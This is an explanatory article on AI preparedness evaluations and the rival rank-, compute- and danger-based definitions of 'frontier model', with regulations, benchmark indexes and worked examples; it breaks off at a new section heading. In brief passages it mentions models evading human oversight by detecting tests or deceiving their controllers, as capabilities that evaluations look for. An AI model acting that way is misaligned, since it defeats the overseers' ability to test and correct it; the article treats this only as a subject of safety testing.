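# Preparedness evaluations and what AI developers mean by "frontier model"

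## What a frontier model and a preparedness evaluation are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that developers, researchers or lawmakers class among the most advanced. A preparedness evaluation tests whether a model has capabilities that could enable severe harm, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon or to break into a well-defended computer network. The name comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Others usually call it a dangerous capability evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies run these tests before they release a new model and use the results to decide who can use it and with what protections.

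The ideas of a frontier model and a preparedness evaluation both took their present form in 2023, but the definition of "frontier model" remains unsettled. *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, published in November 2026, lists two rival definitions of "frontier AI" and no agreed one.

### The basic terms

Most definitions of "frontier model" start from the foundation model, a model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many different tasks. One such model can draft contracts for a law firm, answer an airline's customers and help a student debug a program. The term "general-purpose AI" stresses this breadth, while "foundation model" stresses that other products are built on the model. Requiring breadth excludes some dangerous software. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a narrow drug-discovery system that researchers used to look for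 toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper still excludes such narrow systems from its definition, arguing that more targeted rules would suit them better. "Frontier", as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) points out, is relative to what other models can already do.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). American law repeatedly uses the figure 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need almost 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips sharing the work perfectly would need about 116 days.

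*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) largely shaped what the tests look for. It distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it has a propensity to use those abilities harmfully. Preparedness evaluations mostly measure capability. In a simple cyber test, for instance, the tester gives the model a program with a hidden flaw and checks whether it can find the flaw and write code to exploit it. The paper lists nine capabilities worth testing for. Some are offensive, such as weapons acquisition and hacking. Others would help a model evade human oversight, such as the ability to tell whether it is being tested or in real use. The paper is concerned with harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its rule of thumb is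 to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself goes wrong, regardless of how likely either is.

A test score also depends on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to draw out the most a model can do. A model may fail a hacking exercise in a plain chat window but pass it when testers let it run code, give it fifty attempts and use a version not trained to refuse. A low score after little elicitation is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a capability. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments after release when new techniques for enhancing the model appear.

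Developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger required protections. A rough example is "The model lets a non-expert design and synthesize a new chemical weapon." OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines High as covering capabilities that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares different companies' frameworks and finds that they tend to share thresholds, security for the model's weights, limits on how people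 can use a deployed model, and conditions under which the company will halt deployment. It lists nine companies with thresholds in their policies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model. The developer can train the model to refuse questions about culturing a pathogen, monitor conversations for people who keep asking, or limit access to the model's biology features to laboratories it has vetted. It can also guard the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The other measures depend on this one, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model on other machines, beyond the developer's monitoring, and train the refusals away.

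The public learns about most of this from the system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model. For example, the system card for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, included the company's preparedness findings. OpenAI has promised to publish such findings with every frontier release.

Suppose a company has just trained a model called Heron and classes it as a frontier model, so its safety framework requires testing. Staff run the preparedness evaluations, perhaps with outside experts, and compare the results with the capability thresholds. They then give Heron a capability rating: below a threshold, at it, or treated as if at it because they cannot rule the capability out. A rating at the threshold obliges the company to put safeguards in place, and somebody has to judge whether these are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group makes a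 recommendation and the company's leadership decides. The company then releases Heron to everyone, to a few screened customers, or to nobody. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a longer process, with tests on weaker predecessors before a large training run, tests at intervals during it, and more tests after release, since users find applications that the developer never thought of.

### How the word spread

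The term "frontier" entered policy debate through research papers written partly by staff of the companies concerned. Shevlane and colleagues, writing in May 2023, included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They "loosely" defined frontier models as those that came close to or exceeded the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and that differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They added the second condition because researchers understand novel models less well.

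Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by their potential danger instead of their rank among other models. Their definition covered "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities" sufficient for severe risks to public safety. Seven people worked on both papers, so the change hardly reflects two rival camps. The word "could" was deliberate, because many of the practices Anderljung and colleagues proposed, especially testing, have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. A definition limited to models with proven dangerous capabilities would apply too late. They conceded that their wording was not precise enough for regulators, and suggested a very large amount of training compute as a possible initial way to identify such models.

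Governments and companies took up the word "frontier" that same month. On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that these explicitly targeted models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the founding of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and practices (Anthropic, 2023).

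Governments then adopted the word at the AI safety summits, the first of which took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, the participating governments said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, by which they meant highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. They also included "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, which Anderljung and colleagues had excluded.

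At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies were based in the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, among other places, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Their definition of frontier AI dropped the narrow systems but kept the comparison with the most advanced models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds for intolerable risk, according to the copy of the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

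Statutes on frontier models came last. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 traces the law to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then convened a working group, which reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53, a much narrower bill, on September 29 of that year. That made California the first state to regulate frontier developers directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). New York followed, and then Illinois in July 2026.

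President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on June 2, 2026, creates the category of "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong in it, with the help of a classified test of their hacking abilities. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of "frontier models". It sets separate duties for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

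### Three senses of the label

Underneath these texts lie three different tests for belonging.

When defined by rank, a frontier model is one that matches or beats the best models of its time. The Seoul commitments compare it with the most advanced models, while the Frontier Model Forum's membership rule compares it with all models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months.

A model is a frontier model under the compute-based definition if its training took more than a fixed number of operations, which the state laws set at 10^26.

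A frontier model can be defined by the danger it poses, as a model whose capabilities could enable severe harm. Anderljung and colleagues proposed this definition, and the executive order uses a version limited to hacking.

A model can be frontier by one of these definitions and not by the others. Suppose that Heron's developer had unusually good data and efficient methods, and trained it with 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the legal threshold. Heron beats every rival on the usual benchmarks, but thorough testing shows that it gives a would-be attacker little help. Heron is then frontier by rank, but not by compute or danger. Before the testing, it would also have counted as frontier by danger, because it still *could* have had the dangerous capabilities.

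If a dozen newer models outperform Heron over the next eighteen months, it will no longer be frontier by rank, even though nobody has altered it and its training compute is the same. If somebody also connects it to a set of security tools in that time and finds that it can use them to break into company networks, it will become frontier by danger. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) allows for such changes because its definition has no fixed compute threshold and lets the boundary shift with the tools and permissions that a model has in use.

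The gaps between definitions affect real companies as well. Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada both signed the Seoul commitments on frontier AI. But Schwab and colleagues, who used California's compute threshold to identify which countries have a frontier developer, classified France and Canada as having none. According to published estimates, neither company had trained a model above that threshold by July 30, 2026.

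### What hangs on the label

Whether a developer has promised to test a model depends on whether the model counts as frontier. The Seoul signatories specified that every reference to models or systems in their text meant frontier ones only. A signatory that does not consider a new model frontier has therefore made no commitment in that text to assess its risks or hold it back. OpenAI's promise to publish preparedness findings likewise applies to frontier releases.

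In the three states, the label brings legal duties. Michelle Lopes Maldonado wrote in Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that lawmakers want the category so they can put extra safety requirements on a small group of models that might cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, without burdening relatively benign ones. California's law requires advanced developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections. Illinois goes further by requiring developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues stress in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The heavier obligations fall on companies with more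 than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois law and New York's amended one both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, interprets the laws as covering anyone whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the developer has its offices, which includes practically every major developer in the world.

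At the federal level, the executive order allows a developer to give government agencies early access to a covered frontier model, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. The White House finished the detailed framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers as one of the open questions.

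The label also gives a company standing. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the four founding companies' announcement of the Forum, opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to making them safe. A company without a frontier model could not join, however careful it was. Members became part of a body that planned to identify best practices for the whole field and share what it learned with governments.

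## Frontier as a rank among current models

Definitions that treat "frontier" as a rank differ on which other models to compare a model against and how far behind them it can be and still qualify.

The Frontier Model Forum calls a general-purpose model "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison uses "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". Models released within the past year therefore don't affect whether a new model qualifies.

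In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits for developers of general-purpose models and systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". A system here means a model and the software and tools around it.

The Seoul commitments allow no such delay. In AGORA's copy of the text, they cover highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

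The Forum's rule and the auditing rule usually give the same answer, because the best widely deployed model a year ago was normally the state of the art at the time. They can differ when a model only equals that earlier one, which is enough for Brundage and colleagues but not for the Forum. They can also differ because the Forum considers only widely deployed models, whereas "state of the art" could include models that a company has built but not released.

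### How the Epoch index merges benchmarks

None of these rules can work without a measure of performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, scored here from 0 to 1. Epoch assumes that a model's score on it depends on the model's general capability (C) and on the benchmark's difficulty (D) and slope (a):

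expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise with capability. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 160 and slope 0.2, a model at 150 should score about 12% and a model at 174 about 94%.

Epoch estimates the difficulties from all the results it has, fitting all the numbers at once. If models that do well elsewhere fail a particular benchmark, that benchmark gets a high difficulty. Epoch can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as each has results on at least four benchmarks. The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

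Each refit can move the scores of models that have not changed. Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November 11, 2026, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, listed it at 169, behind the new leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 174.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model was five points behind the leader on Epoch's index on September 1, 2026. Epoch put the average gap at eight points, or about four months.

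*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, so the one-year rules are easy to apply. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, published by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The highest score overall was 368, by Fable 5.2.

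The lag has not narrowed steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at its release on November 4, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch sees some evidence that their developers tune them harder for benchmarks, in which case the real gap is larger. The figures also depend on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that measuring all historical models with one set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. Once two models score near 100% on an old test, it can no longer show which is better.

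### Which models count

The table applies the three rules to five models in early December 2026.

| Model | Position | Forum | Auditing paper | Seoul, read strictly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 on Epoch's index | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 on Epoch's index | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 93 days behind (Raschka) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon Ergo (open-weight) | 177 days behind (Raschka) | Yes | Yes | No |
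| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 on Epoch's index | No | No | No |

The two open-weight models qualify easily under the one-year rules. If no closed model had reached Ergo's score until 177 days ago, Ergo must be better than every closed model available a year ago.

GPT-5 was still among the leading models in late 2025. It no longer counts as frontier under the auditing rule because the state of the art reached its level 16 months ago. Under the Forum's rule, it kept its frontier status until November 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November 2025 but did not count as a competitor until it had been widely available for a year.

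On the strict reading, the Seoul commitments cover very few models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two as the models at the top of Epoch's index. If only they count, then 14 of the 16 original signatories had no frontier model in early December for the commitments to apply to. That can hardly have been the intention. The phrase "most advanced models" is plural, and a looser reading would count the best ten or so, so that a model only had to match the tenth. The text does not specify how many to include, so each signatory has to decide.

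### Hard cases

Like the invented Heron, a model can lose its rank without changing, but the rules differ on how soon. Under the Forum's rule, a model that leads on release keeps its frontier status until a year after another model overtakes it. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index from September 2026 until Fable 5.2 overtook it in November. On those scores, it will count as a frontier model until November 2027 under the Forum's rule, but it counted for only about two months under the strict Seoul reading.

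A model that leads in only some domains is harder to classify. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra performed on mathematics benchmarks like a model with an overall score of 170, a record, but on software engineering like a model at 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. If the Seoul definition requires a model to match the best in every capability, no model qualified at that point, since each of the two leaders trailed the other in at least one domain. If the definition refers to overall performance, GPT-6 Astra qualified.

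The Forum's phrase "a range of" benchmarks excludes a model that leads on only one. Kimi K3, for instance, entered a public ranking for website code in first place, according to Mozilla, but trailed well behind Claude Fable 5 on professional office work. A model can also qualify through "high-risk capability assessments", so a general-purpose model that was mediocre at most work could count if it was better at hacking than any model a year old. A general index might miss such a model. Epoch notes that highly specialised models can get low overall scores, and it calculates a separate cyber score using tests that its general index leaves out.

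A system built only for protein design, for example, fails all three definitions because it is not general-purpose. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) would include such a system, since its definition covers models at the frontier of "general-purpose or specialized domains".

Better software around a model can also change its rank. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's scores under two sets of testing software, with the same weights throughout. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's own features, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. At the lowest reasoning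 setting above none, the score rose from 17.5% with the standard software to 98.0% with the adapted software.

Safeguards can also affect where a model ranks. When Claude Fable 5's safety filters flagged a prompt, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get.

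The definitions from Brundage and colleagues and from the Seoul signatories cover systems as well as models, so a company could produce a frontier system by putting better software around an older model. The Forum's definition covers only models and leaves open which tools a model may use when its performance is measured.

### If progress stops or doubles in speed

Suppose the best score stays at 174 for two years. Under the Forum's rule, as each model released in 2026 turns a year old during 2027, every weaker model stops counting as frontier. By the end of 2027, a model has to beat every other model on the market to qualify, so at most one can. If Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are tied for the best score, neither qualifies. A new model that only matches their score would not qualify either, because it has not outperformed them. There would then be no frontier models under the Forum's rule.

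The auditing rule also drops models that stay below the top, since a model still at 169 after two years is more than a year behind. But a model that ties for the lead is not behind, however old it is, and neither is one that catches up later. The same is true under the Seoul definition. Open-weight developers have recently been three to six months behind, so several could plausibly catch up during a two-year halt. Both rules would then cover a growing number of models, while the Forum's would cover one or none.

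If progress doubled in speed, a one-year rule would count models with very different abilities as "frontier". The best score rose by 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year. At twice that pace, a model that only just met the rule would be about 38 points behind the leader, nearly twice the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Under the strict Seoul reading, a lead like GPT-6 Astra's would last about a month instead of two.

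Slower developers would drop out of the frontier even if their own models kept improving at the same rate. If a developer starts three months behind and keeps its old pace while the leaders double theirs, its lag t months after the leaders speed up is (t + 3)/2 months, for t ≥ 3. The lag reaches 12 months, the limit of the auditing rule, after 21 months.

### Why the Forum chose a wide definition

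The Forum's original definition was narrower. Its 2023 launch announcement (copied on Longterm Wiki) defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition covers only a model more capable than all existing ones, so the four founding companies could not all have had one at the same time.

The Forum now explains it deliberately went beyond the current state of the art to include more organisations "in a position to contribute" to its work. That makes sense for a body whose members exchange safety practices and information about threats, because a company six months behind the leader will soon face many of the problems the leader faces now. The Forum uses the 12-month rule only for membership, and otherwise describes frontier AI more loosely as the general-purpose models that make up the state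 of the art.

The rule also helps determine which companies can join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Membership* requires a firm to show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. A firm can therefore meet this requirement without having the best current model, and the word "deploy" leaves room for firms that mainly serve models at scale. The firm must also publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a deployment, support outside evaluations, and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

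Membership is therefore weak evidence about any particular model. A membership definition also serves a different purpose from one that triggers safety duties. Admitting one company too many to the Forum does little harm, but a law using the same rule would burden developers of ordinary models if the rule were too broad and leave dangerous models untested if it were too narrow. Brundage and colleagues address breadth by recommending a basic level of audit for frontier AI generally and a stricter one for the companies closest to the state of the art.

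### Benchmarks and danger

The main advantage of defining the frontier by rank is that the definition stays current as models improve. If developers find a way to train equally capable models with less compute, a training-compute threshold might need revising, but a rank would not. A rank also picks out the models with the newest abilities, which researchers have had the least time to study.

But a model's rank depends on which benchmarks are used, and none of the three definitions names any. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Epoch's index in September 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 points, five fewer than Fable 5.1 and no more than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* ranked it eighth among 202 comparable models. The Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests, including scientific coding and expert-level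 exam questions.

The ranking of November's leading models also varied by index. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly level on Epoch's index, while Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, based on 206 tasks from fields where the researchers expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. That selection is reasonable for tracking economic value, but a different one could produce a different leader.

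A developer can make such choices in its own favour. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned" and state of the art in software engineering, among other fields, but Lee's software ranking and Artificial Analysis's coding index both placed Fable 5.1 ahead. The choice of index matters much less under the one-year rules, because GPT-6 Astra beats the models of late 2025 by a wide margin and counts as frontier whichever index is used. Disputes over benchmarks matter most under the strict Seoul reading and for models close to the one-year line.

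The other weakness, which the Heron example showed, is that a rank does not measure danger, and no choice of benchmarks fixes this. Even a top rank is a poor guide to what a model can do in absolute terms. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The Forum's "high-risk capability assessments" add dangerous abilities to the comparison, but a model still qualifies by outperforming others, whether or not its abilities are enough to cause severe harm.

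A model can also be dangerous long after it falls behind. If Ergo's score stays the same, the model will cross the one-year line in June 2027 and no longer count as frontier under either the Forum's rule or the auditing rule. Anyone who has downloaded it will still be able to use every ability it had in December 2026, perhaps with better tools.

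## Frontier as an amount of training compute

Unlike a definition based on rank, one based on training compute keeps a model in the category permanently and lets the developer calculate before training whether the model will qualify. Two proposals in Congress use the same threshold as the three state laws, 10^26 operations.

### Estimating training compute

A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each of the model's parameters (another word for its weights) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each, which gives a common rule of thumb:

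training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for these the rule counts only the parameters in use.

California's threshold of 10^26 operations includes compute used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A model can therefore cross the threshold during reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. For example, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% below the threshold. If reinforcement learning takes another 5 × 10^24 operations, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26, which is above it.

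Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware and the length of the training run. Suppose a developer used 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and kept them busy 40% of the time. Together the chips would average 8 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^26 operations over a main training run of 139 days. Epoch AI uses either method where developers publish the details. Where they don't, it estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores.

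This close to the threshold, small differences in how operations are counted matter. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates its attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on them, which takes six. Generation would therefore use a quarter of the 5 × 10^24 operations. If the developer left them out, its total would be 9.975 × 10^25 and the model would fall below the threshold. The statute refers to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both steps, but it doesn't mention generation.

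### How 10^26 became the American line

The figure was first used in American policy as a placeholder. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper written soon after the SB 1047 veto.

The order's main definition covered broadly trained models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

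The order also required companies to report on these models and told the Department of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to the Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market had yet exceeded 10^26. The order is no longer in force, but later bills kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the one for biological data.

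California's SB 1047 had two successive definitions of the models it covered in 2024. The version the state Senate passed in May covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model could in 2024. If better methods later made that performance possible with 2 × 10^25 operations, models of that size would have been covered too.

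After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the performance clause with a cost condition. A model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. The bill would therefore no longer have covered cheap but capable models, and it would have stopped covering models above 10^26 operations once they became cheap enough to train. At a hypothetical $2 an hour for the chips described above, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so a 28% fall in that price would have exempted a model at the compute threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million.

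SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its cost or capabilities. To count as a "frontier developer", a company must itself have used that much compute on the model, or intend to. A company that has only begun a large enough training run appears to qualify, while a start-up that downloads a frontier model and adapts it with 10^23 operations does not.

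New York's legislature first used a different definition. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set two conditions, a threshold of 10^26 operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model (smaller models trained on its outputs) if their own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition and drops the cost condition and the distillation clause. It exempts universities' academic research and applies only to models developed,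 deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

Illinois used the same definition in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, kept the 10^26 threshold in their June 2026 discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They kept it again in the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill they introduced with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it passes, it will displace most of what the three states require of frontier developers,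 so its definition will matter more than theirs.

### The revenue test

Under the state laws, exceeding the compute threshold alone brings only light duties. The main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

In California, every frontier developer that releases a new frontier model has to publish a transparency report giving the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts. Every frontier developer also has to report critical safety incidents, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A company with $499 million in revenue could therefore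 release a frontier model without telling the public whether anyone had tested its ability to help make a weapon. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* and the text of the New York law show that, in both California and New York, the civil penalties for failing to publish or report also apply only to large developers.

The California legislature said in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation might then be needed.

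Revenue is a questionable way to identify the leading companies. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it sells much. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales pass $500 million during 2027 does not count as large until January 2028. The test also includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a large retailer counts as large from the start.

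New York's 2025 bill imposed its main duties on any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The March 2026 amendment covered fewer companies because it replaced the spending threshold with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again uses spending as a criterion. The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo yearly compliance audits, while very large ones would also have a licensed outside body assess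 whether their protections were adequate.

The table applies these tests to four invented companies, each of which has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue over 3 years | AI spending over 3 years | State laws | Great American draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | $10 million | $15 million | $3 billion | Basic duties | Not covered | Basic duties |
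| Start-up | $200 million | $300 million | $3 billion | Basic duties | Basic duties | Large |
| Software company | $2 billion | $5.5 billion | $800 million | Large | Large | Basic duties |
| Leading AI company | $20 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion | Large | Large | Very large |

The Great American draft does not cover the research laboratory because it requires even an ordinary frontier developer to have more than $50 million in annual revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws have no such minimum. The FRONTIER Act drops this minimum for basic duties but keeps a revenue condition for the higher tiers, so a laboratory with almost no sales could spend any amount and never count as a large developer.

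### The European presumption

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and a model trained with more compute than the threshold is presumed to have them. The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category, based on criteria such as its parameters, training data, benchmark results and number of users. In the American laws, by contrast, the threshold alone determines whether a model is frontier.

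According to the Center for Data Innovation, a developer whose model exceeds the European compute threshold can contest its classification by demonstrating that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The European rule thus uses compute to select models and settles disputed cases by comparing their capabilities with those of the most advanced models.

Heron, the hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, is not a frontier model under California law, but EU law presumes that it poses systemic risk. Its developer could hardly rebut that presumption by comparing Heron with the most advanced models, because Heron outperforms them all. The developer of a mediocre model trained with the same amount of compute would have a better case.

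The Commission can amend the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, and the AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The lower threshold also covers many more models. At one count, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations.

### The case for a compute line

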